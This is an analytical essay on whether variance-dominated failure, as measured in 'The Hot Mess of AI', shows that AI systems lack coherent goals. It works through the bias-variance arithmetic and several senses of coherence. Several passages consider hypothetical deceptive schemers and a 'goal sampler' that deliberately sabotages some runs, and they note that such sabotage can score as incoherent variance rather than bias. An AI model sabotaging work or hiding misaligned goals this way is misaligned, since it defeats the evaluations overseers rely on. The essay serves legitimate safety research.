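# Does variance-dominated failure show that an AI system lacks a coherent goal?

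## The claim and the measurement behind it

A large language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible continuation is and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two independent attempts, or runs, by the same model at the same task therefore diverge, and a model that fails the task may fail it differently each time.

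*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents follow emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit. Twelve models each attempted 73 tasks three times. For 30.6% of the 876 pairs of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. The models were often able to carry out the required steps they left out of failed runs. Ten of the twelve completed more than half of these steps in another run of the same task.

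A model whose failures vary from one attempt to the next may seem to have no particular goal. A pilot bent on sabotage would presumably skip the critical step every time, whereas an agent that skips one step now and a different one later looks more like it is muddling through. The difference matters for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns misaligned goals, which a system pursues although its developers did not intend them. If failures come from such a goal, developers have to find it and train it out, whereas preventing failures that come from muddle is closer to ordinary accident prevention.

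Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this contrast by splitting a model's error into the part that repeats from run to run and the part that changes, called the variance. They read high variance as a sign that the model is not pursuing any stable goal. The work came out of a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic and appeared at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an opinion piece on technology policy, expected the claim to enter discussions of governance. Kinne accepts the measurements but disputes the step from them to a claim about the system's goals, objecting that high variance does not amount to incoherence.

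### Bias, variance and the variance share

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the two parts of error with a shooting arcade, where teams of five friends share a rifle and fire one shot each. If a team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, the error is bias. This pattern lets us predict that the next shot will land in the same area, and it suggests a cause, such as a bent gunsight. If the shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye with no tendency to one side, the error is variance, which Kahneman and colleagues call noise. A team can have both faults at once.

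For an AI model, replace the five shots with many runs of one task. Bias is how far the model's typical answer lies from the right one: it is what remains of the error after averaging over the runs. Variance measures how far single runs stray from the model's own typical answer. With squared distances the two add up exactly:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 108, 110, 110 and 112 on four runs. Its average answer is 110, so the bias is 10 and the squared bias is 100. The squared distances of the answers from their own average are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the variance is 2. The total error, the mean squared distance from 100, is 100 + 2 = 102. If the four answers were instead 90, 95, 105 and 110, their average would be 100, so the bias would be zero and the whole error of 62.5 would be variance.

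The variance share is variance divided by total error. It is about 0.02 for the first set of answers and 1 for the second. Failure is variance-dominated when the share is above one half. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so questions with more error count for more. The share doesn't depend on the size of the error, so one model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher share.

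Kahneman and colleagues also point out that someone who sees only the bullet holes from the back of the target, with no bull's-eye marked, can tell which teams' shots scatter but not which teams are biased. Measuring variance therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, but measuring bias does. Computing the variance share also requires it, because the share's denominator is total error, which includes bias. So Hägele and colleagues could compute the share only for tasks with a known right outcome.

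Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to a training procedure. They train a model many times, with different random seeds or different samples of data, and measure how much the resulting models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead take one fixed model and run it repeatedly. The randomness comes from the sampling of its output and, on the multiple-choice tests, also from the worked examples that precede the question. They drew ten sets of examples and made three runs with each, so some of the variance on those tests reflects sensitivity to the prompt rather than random sampling of the output. The measure would have little to do with goals if it compared retrained models, because it would then describe a training procedure rather than a single system that somebody might deploy.

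### The experiments

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues mostly used Qwen3 versions with up to 32 billion parameters, and they repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.

The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on broad general knowledge. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to repair real software, and unit tests (small automatic checks) are used to determine whether the repair works. The safety questions, from Model-Written Evals, cover topics such as a model's wish to survive and its willingness to accept changes to its objectives. Each question was run at least 30 times. A check with 100 runs per question showed that averages over the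 whole test settle at around 30 runs, though estimates for a single question may not.

Letters from A to D can't be averaged like numbers, so on multiple-choice questions Hägele and colleagues treat each answer as a probability distribution over the options and measure distances between distributions. They found similar patterns with several such measures. They also asked the frontier models for a probability on each option instead of a single letter, so their answers could express uncertainty. On SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each run passed and compared the results with a perfect record. A unit test that fails in all 30 runs adds only bias, while one that passes in 15 of the 30 adds equal amounts of bias and variance.

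The clearest finding is that the variance share rose with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found this rise across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. For coding, they used the number of actions the agent took instead of reasoning length. On SWE-bench, the starting level and the steepness of the rise differed a good deal between models. The variance share started high and rose gently for o4-mini, while it started lowest and rose fastest for o3-mini.

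Questions that draw long reasoning also tend to be harder, so this result might only mean that models scatter more on hard questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task at the median length. The longer runs had a substantially higher variance share at nearly the same accuracy, and difficulty cannot explain that gap. It is still unclear whether long reasoning produces scatter or whether runs that have gone off track simply continue for longer. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think more, slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4, which counts against the idea that length alone causes the scatter.

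Averaging helps more. Pooling several runs of o4-mini into one answer reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it cannot undo its actions and start again.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On MMLU, their variance share fell with size for easy questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest ones, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Gemma 3 followed much the same pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. Hägele and colleagues also cite small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, and a 2023 opinion survey, as signs that more capable systems behave less consistently. But in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) went back to the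 multiple-choice data with four other measures of inconsistency. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. So it appears that a model's variance share can rise without the model changing its answer more often.

These models date from mid-2025 and are several generations behind the current ones. Newer models still vary on long tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5's scores on repeated runs of the same task had an average standard deviation of 13.6 points, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most, at 16.9 points, but its overall benchmark score was the steadiest because the variations cancel out across tasks. Answers to short, clear questions vary much less. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, 175 such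 questions 20 times each and found the equivalent of 1.06 distinct positions per question. Neither study computed a variance share for these models, so it is not known whether the 2025 trend still holds.

### The conclusion and its revision

Hägele and colleagues conclude from their results that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably do so in inconsistent ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still see a danger in AI systems coherently pursuing badly chosen goals that developers trained them to pursue, and they want relatively more research on reward hacking (a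 system's exploiting flaws in how its training is scored) and on the mis-specification of goals.

The paper's first version called the variance share simply "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected that readers would take the word in its everyday sense, that the results on model size were mixed at best, and that the experiments did not support any conclusions about superintelligent systems. One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The reply also listed properties the study had not measured, including whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

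The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* already uses the term that was eventually kept, "error-incoherence". The blog post changed more. Its heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" was narrowed to a claim about errors only. A statement that the findings shift alignment priorities became advice to worry relatively more about reward hacking, and the list of implications gained an item on the limits of the framework. But the paper's conclusion still contains the sentence about "any stable goal", next to the renamed measure. The new name describes the quantity better, but it doesn't connect the quantity with goals.

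Hägele and colleagues state limits that bear directly on that connection. Their method needs well-defined targets, so it can reveal less about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They did not investigate why variance grows with length. They also believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were not meaningfully mis-specified, and they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The forecast of accidents therefore rests on tasks where a badly chosen goal was unlikely to appear.

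The measure also covers only outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail) from trajectory consistency (whether the agent takes similar steps each time). Hägele and colleagues measure outcome consistency across runs. A model could score low on this and still be consistent within runs, pursuing one aim throughout each.

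### The inference step by step

Take a coherent goal, for now, to be an aim that stays the same over time and across runs and that organises what the system does. The argument from variance then comes in two strengths. In its strong form it is a claim about the system:

1. On a given task, most of the system's error is variance.
2. If a coherent goal lay behind the failures, they would lead to the same outcome on every run.
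3. So no coherent goal lies behind the failures.
4. A system that had a coherent goal would show it in its failures as well as its successes.
5. So the system has no coherent goal.

The weak form concerns one task and only wrong goals:

1. On a given task, most of the system's error is variance.
2. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal on this task would reach the same wrong outcome run after run, and that would count as bias.
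3. So the system is not consistently pursuing a wrong goal on this task.

Hägele and colleagues never state the strong form outright. Their remark about "any stable goal" describes failures, so it goes only as far as the strong form's third line, and their forecast about misaligned goals is closer to the weak form. Readers who conclude that today's models have no real aims are going beyond what the paper claims. The weak form is much easier to defend because it allows that the system may be pursuing the right goal badly, a different wrong goal on each run, or a wrong goal on some other task. Even so, the word "most" needs care, since a variance share of 0.6 still leaves two fifths of the error as bias.

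There is a companion argument that runs from bias to misalignment. Hägele and colleagues gloss bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal" and say that bias-dominated failures correspond to systematic misalignment. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. On a given task, most of the system's error is bias.
2. A failure that repeats on every run has a stable cause, and that cause is a goal other than the intended one.
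3. So the system is pursuing a misaligned goal.

The shooting arcade example counts against both arguments. Every team is aiming at the bull's-eye. One team's shots cluster tightly in the wrong place because its gunsight is bent, and another's scatter because its marksmen are poor. Neither pattern comes from having the wrong target or no target.

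## What it means for a system to have a coherent goal

Whether scattered errors count against a coherent goal depends on what "coherent" means, and people in this debate have used the word in several senses. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues introduce incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". This description combines faults that can occur separately. An archer shooting in a gusty wind gets unpredictable results, but has one objective throughout and does nothing to undermine it. Someone who diets from Monday to Saturday and binges every Sunday is predictable, but undermines their own efforts.

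### Five senses of coherence

The sense of "coherent goal" closest to the measurements is cross-run consistency, which means that separate runs of the same task have the same outcome. Checking it requires only a record of how each run ended. A system can be consistent in this sense without having any aims.

Within-run consistency means that a system pursues the same aim throughout a single run. To judge this, an observer has to look at the steps and work out what they were for. Hägele and colleagues illustrate incoherent failure with an AI that is running a power plant and gets distracted by French poetry. That AI lacks within-run consistency, but it could still have cross-run consistency. If the same poem distracted it at the same point on every run, the plant would melt down every time and the variance share would be zero.

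Economists and decision theorists describe an agent with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. They call the agent coherent if it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. By this standard, a machine has a coherent goal if a single utility function describes its behaviour well.

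Engineers look for feedback correction, in which the system detects a deviation from its aim and acts to undo it. They can test for this by disturbing the system. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat runs the heating for longer until the room returns to the chosen temperature. A timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning doesn't respond to the open window, even if it serves its purpose on most days.

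Coherence can also mean that a system's parts work together rather than undercut each other. The parts may be components, habits or decisions at different times. In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter gave the example of someone who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it, despite a track record showing that they won't follow through. Each episode has a purpose, but the episodes cancel out. Another commenter suggested asking how much the system could gain from small rearrangements of its existing parts.

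Consider a house whose heater aims for 22 degrees and whose air conditioner aims for 18. Between those temperatures, both machines run at once and work against each other, so the house could gain a great deal from coordinating them. Each machine still corrects deviations well, and the room ends up in the same narrow temperature band every day. The house has feedback correction and consistency across runs, but its parts don't work together.

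### The senses applied to five cases

The critical LessWrong post argued that a rock would count as extremely coherent by the paper's definition, and so would a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher and the last author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, agreed about the broken model. He said the rock's coherence was undefined until someone specified a training objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with it.

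That is right about the variance share, which needs a target. But the rock does the same thing on every run whether or not anyone has chosen a target, and neither object has a goal. Another commenter replied that the paper is about highly capable systems, so its treatment of rocks hardly matters. This is a fair defence of studying how consistency changes with capability, but it doesn't justify inferring a goal from consistency.

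A thermostat passes every test in an ordinary room. But if someone puts a candle beneath it, the thermostat will leave the heating off while the house freezes, so the description "keeps the house at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour only under ordinary conditions.

A skilled archer in gusty wind keeps the same goal throughout each draw and from one shot to the next, but the arrows land all over the target. We can still predict a good deal from the description "is trying to hit the bull's-eye." The archer will wait for a lull, turn if someone moves the target, keep correcting each shot until the arrow leaves the bow, and adjust after a miss.

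The remaining case is a goal sampler, an imaginary system that draws a new aim at the start of each run and then pursues it competently. Suppose it controls the heating in a building where the right temperature is 20 degrees. On each run it draws 14, 17, 23 or 26 degrees with equal probability and holds the building at that temperature whatever the weather. The average over many runs is 20, so the bias is zero. The squared distances from the average are 36, 9, 9 and 36, so the variance is 22.5 and the variance share is 1. The failures are therefore maximally incoherent by this measure, even though the system steadily and skilfully pursued a wrong aim in every run.

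If the sampler instead drew from 22, 24, 26 and 28 degrees, its average would be 25 degrees, with a squared bias of 25 and a variance of 5. The variance share would fall to about 0.17 because the wrong aims would lie in different places relative to the target. The system would still pursue its aims exactly as firmly as before.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion considered a similar model, one that "randomly samples an objective, then pursues this objective", and doubted that it would be stable. If it forgets much of what it was doing yesterday, it is liable to draw a different aim today and end up flailing. This is a serious objection for a system that has to keep its aim in an unreliable memory. But a language model receives the text it has already written in a run as input at every later step, so an aim it writes down early can steer the rest of the run and disappear when the run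 ends, at least if the text of the run fits within the model's input limit.

In a reply about deceptive schemers, models that hide a misaligned goal from their developers, Sohl-Dickstein argued that a schemer's failures would be bias-dominated because it would consistently bring about an outcome the developers don't want. That holds for a schemer with the same plan on every run, but not necessarily for a goal sampler. Suppose a goal sampler draws sabotage as its aim on three runs in ten and honest work on the others. On a test that it passes when honest and fails when sabotaging, scored 1 or 0, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the variance share is 0.7 even though every failure is deliberate.

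On these five cases the senses come apart as follows:

| Case | Same outcome on every run | Same aim throughout a run | One utility function describes it well | Corrects by feedback | Parts work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Has no aim | Only trivially | No | Has no working parts |
| Broken model | Yes | Has no aim | Only trivially | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ordinary rooms | Yes | Yes |
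| Archer in gusty wind | No | Yes | Yes | Until release | Yes |
| Goal sampler | No | Yes | A different one for each run | Yes | Within a run |

### Why a utility function that fits is not enough

The verdict "only trivially" needs explaining, since anyone can easily write a utility function that fits everything a rock does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out both sides of the dispute about AI risk in which this problem came up.

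According to coherence arguments, you do best, whatever you care about, by assigning consistent numerical values to outcomes and maximising the expected total. Someone with inconsistent preferences may pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Some people concluded from these arguments that advanced AI would tend to be goal-directed, meaning it would consistently do whatever makes the outcomes it favours more likely.

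Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace reconstructs the objection using a creature that twitches on the ground. Suppose we assign a value of 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation, where the situation includes the entire history of the world so far, and a value of 0 to anything else. Every twitch then maximises expected utility. An observer also can't prove that the creature is making wasteful trades. A traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back ends up at home with less money, but may have wanted a few days in Paris. Since all behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that a system does so doesn't help us predict what it will do. It also doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because plenty of behaviour is harmless.

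Grace accepts that some function fits any behaviour, but argues that coherence can still matter by making some behaviours much likelier than others. The function an observer fits may also differ from the preferences and beliefs inside the system. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. A function that rewards standing still fits both cars equally well, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

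Another of Grace's examples is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The program might value exactly this sequence of deals. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives the program or its makers a reason to change it.

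Grace thinks removing such waste would usually make a system better at pursuing goals. For example, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort reversing course. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and humans have stayed inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

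On either side's account, it is nearly trivial to say that some utility function fits a system's behavior. Even the goal sampler, across all its runs, fits a function that rewards 14 degrees after one draw and 26 after another. A high variance share therefore doesn't rule out a fitting utility function. Even when the share is low, the system may not be pursuing what the fitted function rewards.

The claim is more informative if the function is much simpler than a list of the behaviour and predicts what the system will do in new situations. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to quantify this. The archer easily meets both conditions. The broken model is harder to classify, because "prefers to answer A" is simple and always predicts correctly, but adds nothing to the rule "answers A". Grace likewise gives always choosing the option labelled "A" as an example of behaviour that Shah would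 not call goal-directed.

### The 2023 survey

*The Hot Mess of AI* grew out of a 2023 blog post in which Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. In a footnote he restated this in terms of bias and variance, predicting that variance would dominate the failures of a superintelligent AI. He tested the idea by collecting other scientists' opinions.

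Fourteen people filled 15 subject roles, because one person took two. Four subjects listed 60 entities, which included machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five subjects ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. Models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

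Sohl-Dickstein explained coherence to the raters in three ways to reduce ambiguity. He asked how well one can explain the entity's behaviour as optimising a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that these wordings describe different properties. Talk of a fixed utility function or a set of goals suggests an entity that wants something specific and well defined, so a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. On that reading, the survey shows only that more intelligent entities can pursue more complicated and varied goals, which is unsurprising. Self-undermining behaviour comes from parts that push in opposite directions, and an agent with very convoluted values may show none of it.

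The data give this objection some support. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had read the question differently. He also suggested that people may mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

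The survey has more merit than most of its critics on LessWrong allowed. The raters didn't know the hypothesis, they saw the entities in random order, and nobody ranked both qualities. The trend was also larger than the error bars, despite the disagreement about coherence. One commenter thought the raters had noticed something real. Google is surely less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Similarly, a student who learns a theorem superficially can solve more problems than before, but their knowledge is less coherent.

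This kind of coherence, in which parts work together, may well decline as a system gains abilities, but the system could still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If one entity has ten times the capability of another but coherently applies a third as large a fraction, it is still more than three times as effective. His survey had only 11 raters, all of whom knew him personally, and he described it as a pilot, so it is at most suggestive.

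The survey is much weaker evidence about variance. Hägele and colleagues present it next to their experiments on model size, reversing the coherence ranking and labelling the result "error-incoherence", their name for the variance share. But the raters never compared repeated runs, and none of the three wordings mentions them. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein had hoped to replace opinions with objective measures, but his suggestions also measured different things. For machine-learning models, he proposed checking how well performance holds up under small changes to the task or the random seed, which resembles what the paper later measured. For animals and organisations, he proposed estimating how much of a scarce resource they use on activities that don't serve survival or the organisation's mission. That would be closer to a test of whether the parts work together.

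### Which sense each argument needs

The Hot Mess team has since separated some of these senses in replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The co-author who suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency" agreed that other kinds of coherence also matter for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein later added that the measure is separate from how self-consistent a model's successful runs are.

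The strong form of the argument from variance starts from a lack of cross-run consistency and assumes that a coherent goal would lead to the same outcome every time. That is true only if the system has the same aim on every run and is precise enough for that aim to determine the outcome. The goal sampler's aim changes between runs, and the archer is not precise enough.

Defining a coherent goal as one that produces the same outcome on every run would make the assumption true, but the conclusion that no coherent goal lies behind the failures would then only restate the measurement. People who worry about misaligned AI usually have in mind a system that sticks to an aim for as long as it takes and works around obstacles. Such a system needs within-run consistency and feedback correction, and the goal sampler has both.

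Sohl-Dickstein expects that when a variance-dominated model pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal will not stay consistent across instances of the model or over time. He points out that variance accounts for a larger share of the error in longer runs. This is good evidence of inconsistency across instances but poor evidence of inconsistency within a run, because runs that each kept to a different goal would also grow farther apart over time.

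The strong form also assumes that a system with a coherent goal would show it in its failures as well as its successes. That assumption requires a description of the goal that covers both, such as a simple utility function that predicts both good and bad runs. A measure built only from errors cannot provide such a description.

The weak form's conclusion is true of the goal sampler, which pursues a different wrong goal each time. But the weak form still depends on how precisely a system pursues its goal. An archer might aim at the wrong target, one metre to the left of the right one, in gusts that scatter the arrows sideways with a standard deviation of two metres. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so the variance share is 0.8, even though the archer pursued the same wrong goal with every shot.

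The companion argument from bias to misalignment needs a sense of "goal" that excludes the broken model, because all of that model's error is bias, yet it isn't aiming at anything. To infer a misaligned goal from a repeated failure, one would have to show that the system works towards the wrong outcome, for instance by finding another way to reach it when someone blocks the usual one.

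## What a high variance share tells us

Suppose an agent repairs the same piece of software 30 times, and one of the unit tests passes after 27 of the repairs. The variance share for a single pass/fail test equals the fraction of runs that passed, so here it is 0.9. A share that high may make the three failures look like the work of a system with no stable aim, but it reflects only how often the test passed.

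### A single unit test

Hägele and colleagues score a unit test as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1 on every run. Let p be the fraction of runs on which the test passes.

- Error is the average squared distance from 1. A pass lies at distance 0 and a failure at distance 1, so the error is 1 − p.
- The model's average result is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
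- Variance is the average squared distance from p. Passes make up a fraction p of the runs and lie 1 − p away, while failures make up the rest and lie p away. The variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error gives

VARIANCE SHARE = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A test that passes on every run has no error to divide, so its variance share is undefined. For every other test, the variance share equals the pass rate.

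| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that passes a test 3 times out of 30 is as consistent as one that passes 27 times. Each gets its usual result 27 times, and the variance is 0.09 for both. Their variance shares differ only because the first model usually fails and the second usually passes. Failure on a single test is variance-dominated exactly when the system passes more often than not.

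Mistakes can be bias as well as variance. If a test is beyond a model's abilities, the model fails on every run and all of its error is bias. Harder tasks therefore need not have a higher variance share, though one commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought it obvious that they would, reasoning that harder tasks bring more mistakes and that mistakes are variance.

On a pass/fail test, a high variance share means that the system reaches the intended outcome on most runs. If passing takes dozens of well-chosen steps, that is some evidence that the system is pursuing the intended goal and occasionally makes mistakes. In the strong form of the argument from variance, a high share is instead a sign that no coherent goal lies behind the failures. The evidence for the intended goal isn't conclusive, because a system that sabotages its work on a few runs also gets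 a high share, and the share rises as the sabotage becomes rarer. The goal sampler that sabotaged three runs in ten had a share of 0.7, and its share would be 0.99 if it sabotaged only one run in a hundred.

### Many tests together

Over a whole benchmark, the share becomes

VARIANCE SHARE = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This is an average of the pass rates in which each test counts in proportion to how often it fails. Imagine picking one failure at random from all the failures and running the same test again. The variance share is the probability that the test passes this time. (Hägele and colleagues average over the unit tests in a task before adding up the tasks, so a single failure counts for less in a task with many tests.)

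*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. We can sort a model's tests the same way. Tests that it always passes add nothing to the error or the variance, and tests that it never passes add only to the error, so all the variance comes from the tests it sometimes passes.

Tests with low pass rates count for more in the variance share, so the share can't exceed the model's plain average pass rate on the tests it fails at least once. When failure on SWE-bench is variance-dominated, the model must therefore pass those tests more than half the time on average. This fits the results for o3-mini, which performed badly on SWE-bench overall and started from the lowest variance share of the models compared.

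The same amount of scatter can produce very different variance shares. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that Hägele and colleagues also used. When they scored each task from a single run, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to choose the likeliest next word every time.

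If results on different tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to an average variance of 0.1125 per task. The variance share would then be 0.1125 / 0.6, or about 0.19, for an agent that solves 40% of the tasks, and 0.1125 / 0.2, or about 0.56, for an agent that solves 80%. We would call the first agent's failures bias-dominated and the second agent's variance-dominated, although their results vary by the same amount.

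### Multiple-choice answers

Graham and colleagues found a sharper version of the same effect in the multiple-choice scores. When a model answers with a single letter, Hägele and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to that letter and 0 to the others. Their main measure uses logarithms, and zero has no finite logarithm, so they replace the zeros with 10⁻¹², whose natural logarithm is about −27.6. Each run with a wrong answer therefore adds about 27.6 to the total, while a run with the correct answer adds almost nothing.

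Let r be the fraction of runs that give the right answer and m the fraction that give the modal answer, the one the model chooses most often. With L standing for 27.6, Graham and colleagues derive these approximations:

ERROR ≈ (1 − r)L

BIAS² ≈ (m − r)L

VARIANCE ≈ (1 − m)L

The formula for bias depends on how Hägele and colleagues define the model's typical answer. They use a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities that the runs assign to an option and then takes a root. Each run that doesn't choose an option assigns it a probability of 10⁻¹², so in a set of nine runs, each additional vote multiplies an option's weight by more than 20. The modal answer therefore gets nearly all the weight, and the typical answer is almost identical to it.

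If the modal answer is right, m equals r and the bias vanishes, so the variance share is close to 1 even if the model rarely gives any other answer. If the modal answer is wrong, the share is about (1 − m) / (1 − r), which is always below 1.

Graham and colleagues made up four sets of answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues released. The table's last column shows how the same answers would score with squared distances (the Brier score), which Hägele and colleagues used as a check.

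| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Variance share, main measure | Variance share, squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right 8 times out of 9 gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 gets a very low one, even though both give their usual answer equally often. A model that spreads its answers evenly also scores slightly lower than one that leans towards the right answer. Using squared distances instead of the logarithmic measure makes the scores less extreme but keeps them in the same order, so the logarithmic measure exaggerates these differences without causing them.

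Over a set of questions, the variance share is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer to a question, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. Questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time add only to the denominator, so the share can rise as the model learns to answer them, even if the model becomes more consistent.

Suppose a small model always gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong, repeating the same wrong answer to each one on every run. It usually gets the other 60 right but errs on a fifth of the runs. These occasional errors make up 12% of all runs and wrong answers of both kinds make up 52%, so the variance share is about 0.23. A larger model is always wrong on only 10 questions and errs on a tenth of the runs on the other 90. Its occasional errors make up 9% of all runs and its wrong answers 19%, so its variance share is about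 0.47. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its variance share is about twice as high.

Something like this may have happened in the real data. The four other measures that Graham and colleagues computed for the open-weight models were:

- entropy, which is zero when every run gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out
- self-disagreement, or how often two runs on the same question give different answers
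- flip rate, or how often a run departs from the modal answer
- lapse rate, or how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right

In every family, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model on the full GPQA test, on its hardest fifth, and on the hardest MMLU questions.

This is good evidence that the larger models contradict themselves less, but weaker evidence about the errors that remain. Entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate all reach zero when a model answers everything correctly, so rising accuracy tends to lower them, just as it tends to raise the variance share. Graham and colleagues conclude only that the arithmetic alone could produce the trend with model size. The arithmetic can't fully explain the results, because the variance share fell with size on easy MMLU questions and did not rise for Llama 3 on the hard ones, although accuracy improved in both cases.

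### What the share measures at equal accuracy

Hägele and colleagues meant the variance share to measure how much of a model's error comes from variance, not how often the model contradicts itself. In their revised blog post, they write that they "primarily care about the composition of this error" and not about how frequently errors occur.

Taken this way, a score of 1.000 is reasonable for a model that is right 8 times out of 9, because its only mistake departed from its usual answer. One standard way of splitting up classification errors, which Hägele and colleagues describe in an appendix, counts a model as biased on a question only if its most common answer is wrong. The score looks absurd only if we take "incoherence" to mean changing answers often.

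The closed forms also don't cover all the experiments. They apply to single-letter answers, which Hägele and colleagues used to compare the sizes of open-weight models. The main results for frontier models on multiple-choice science questions use probabilities instead, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% on every run, and never changes the other probabilities, has no variance, so its share is 0 even though its most probable answer is right. With probabilities, then, the share is no longer always 1 when the modal answer is correct, unless the model puts all its probability on one option, which is equivalent to giving a single letter. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with both formats, so the choice probably matters little for their results on frontier models. On SWE-bench, however, frontier models also got pass/fail scores,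 and the algebra for unit tests applies to them in full.

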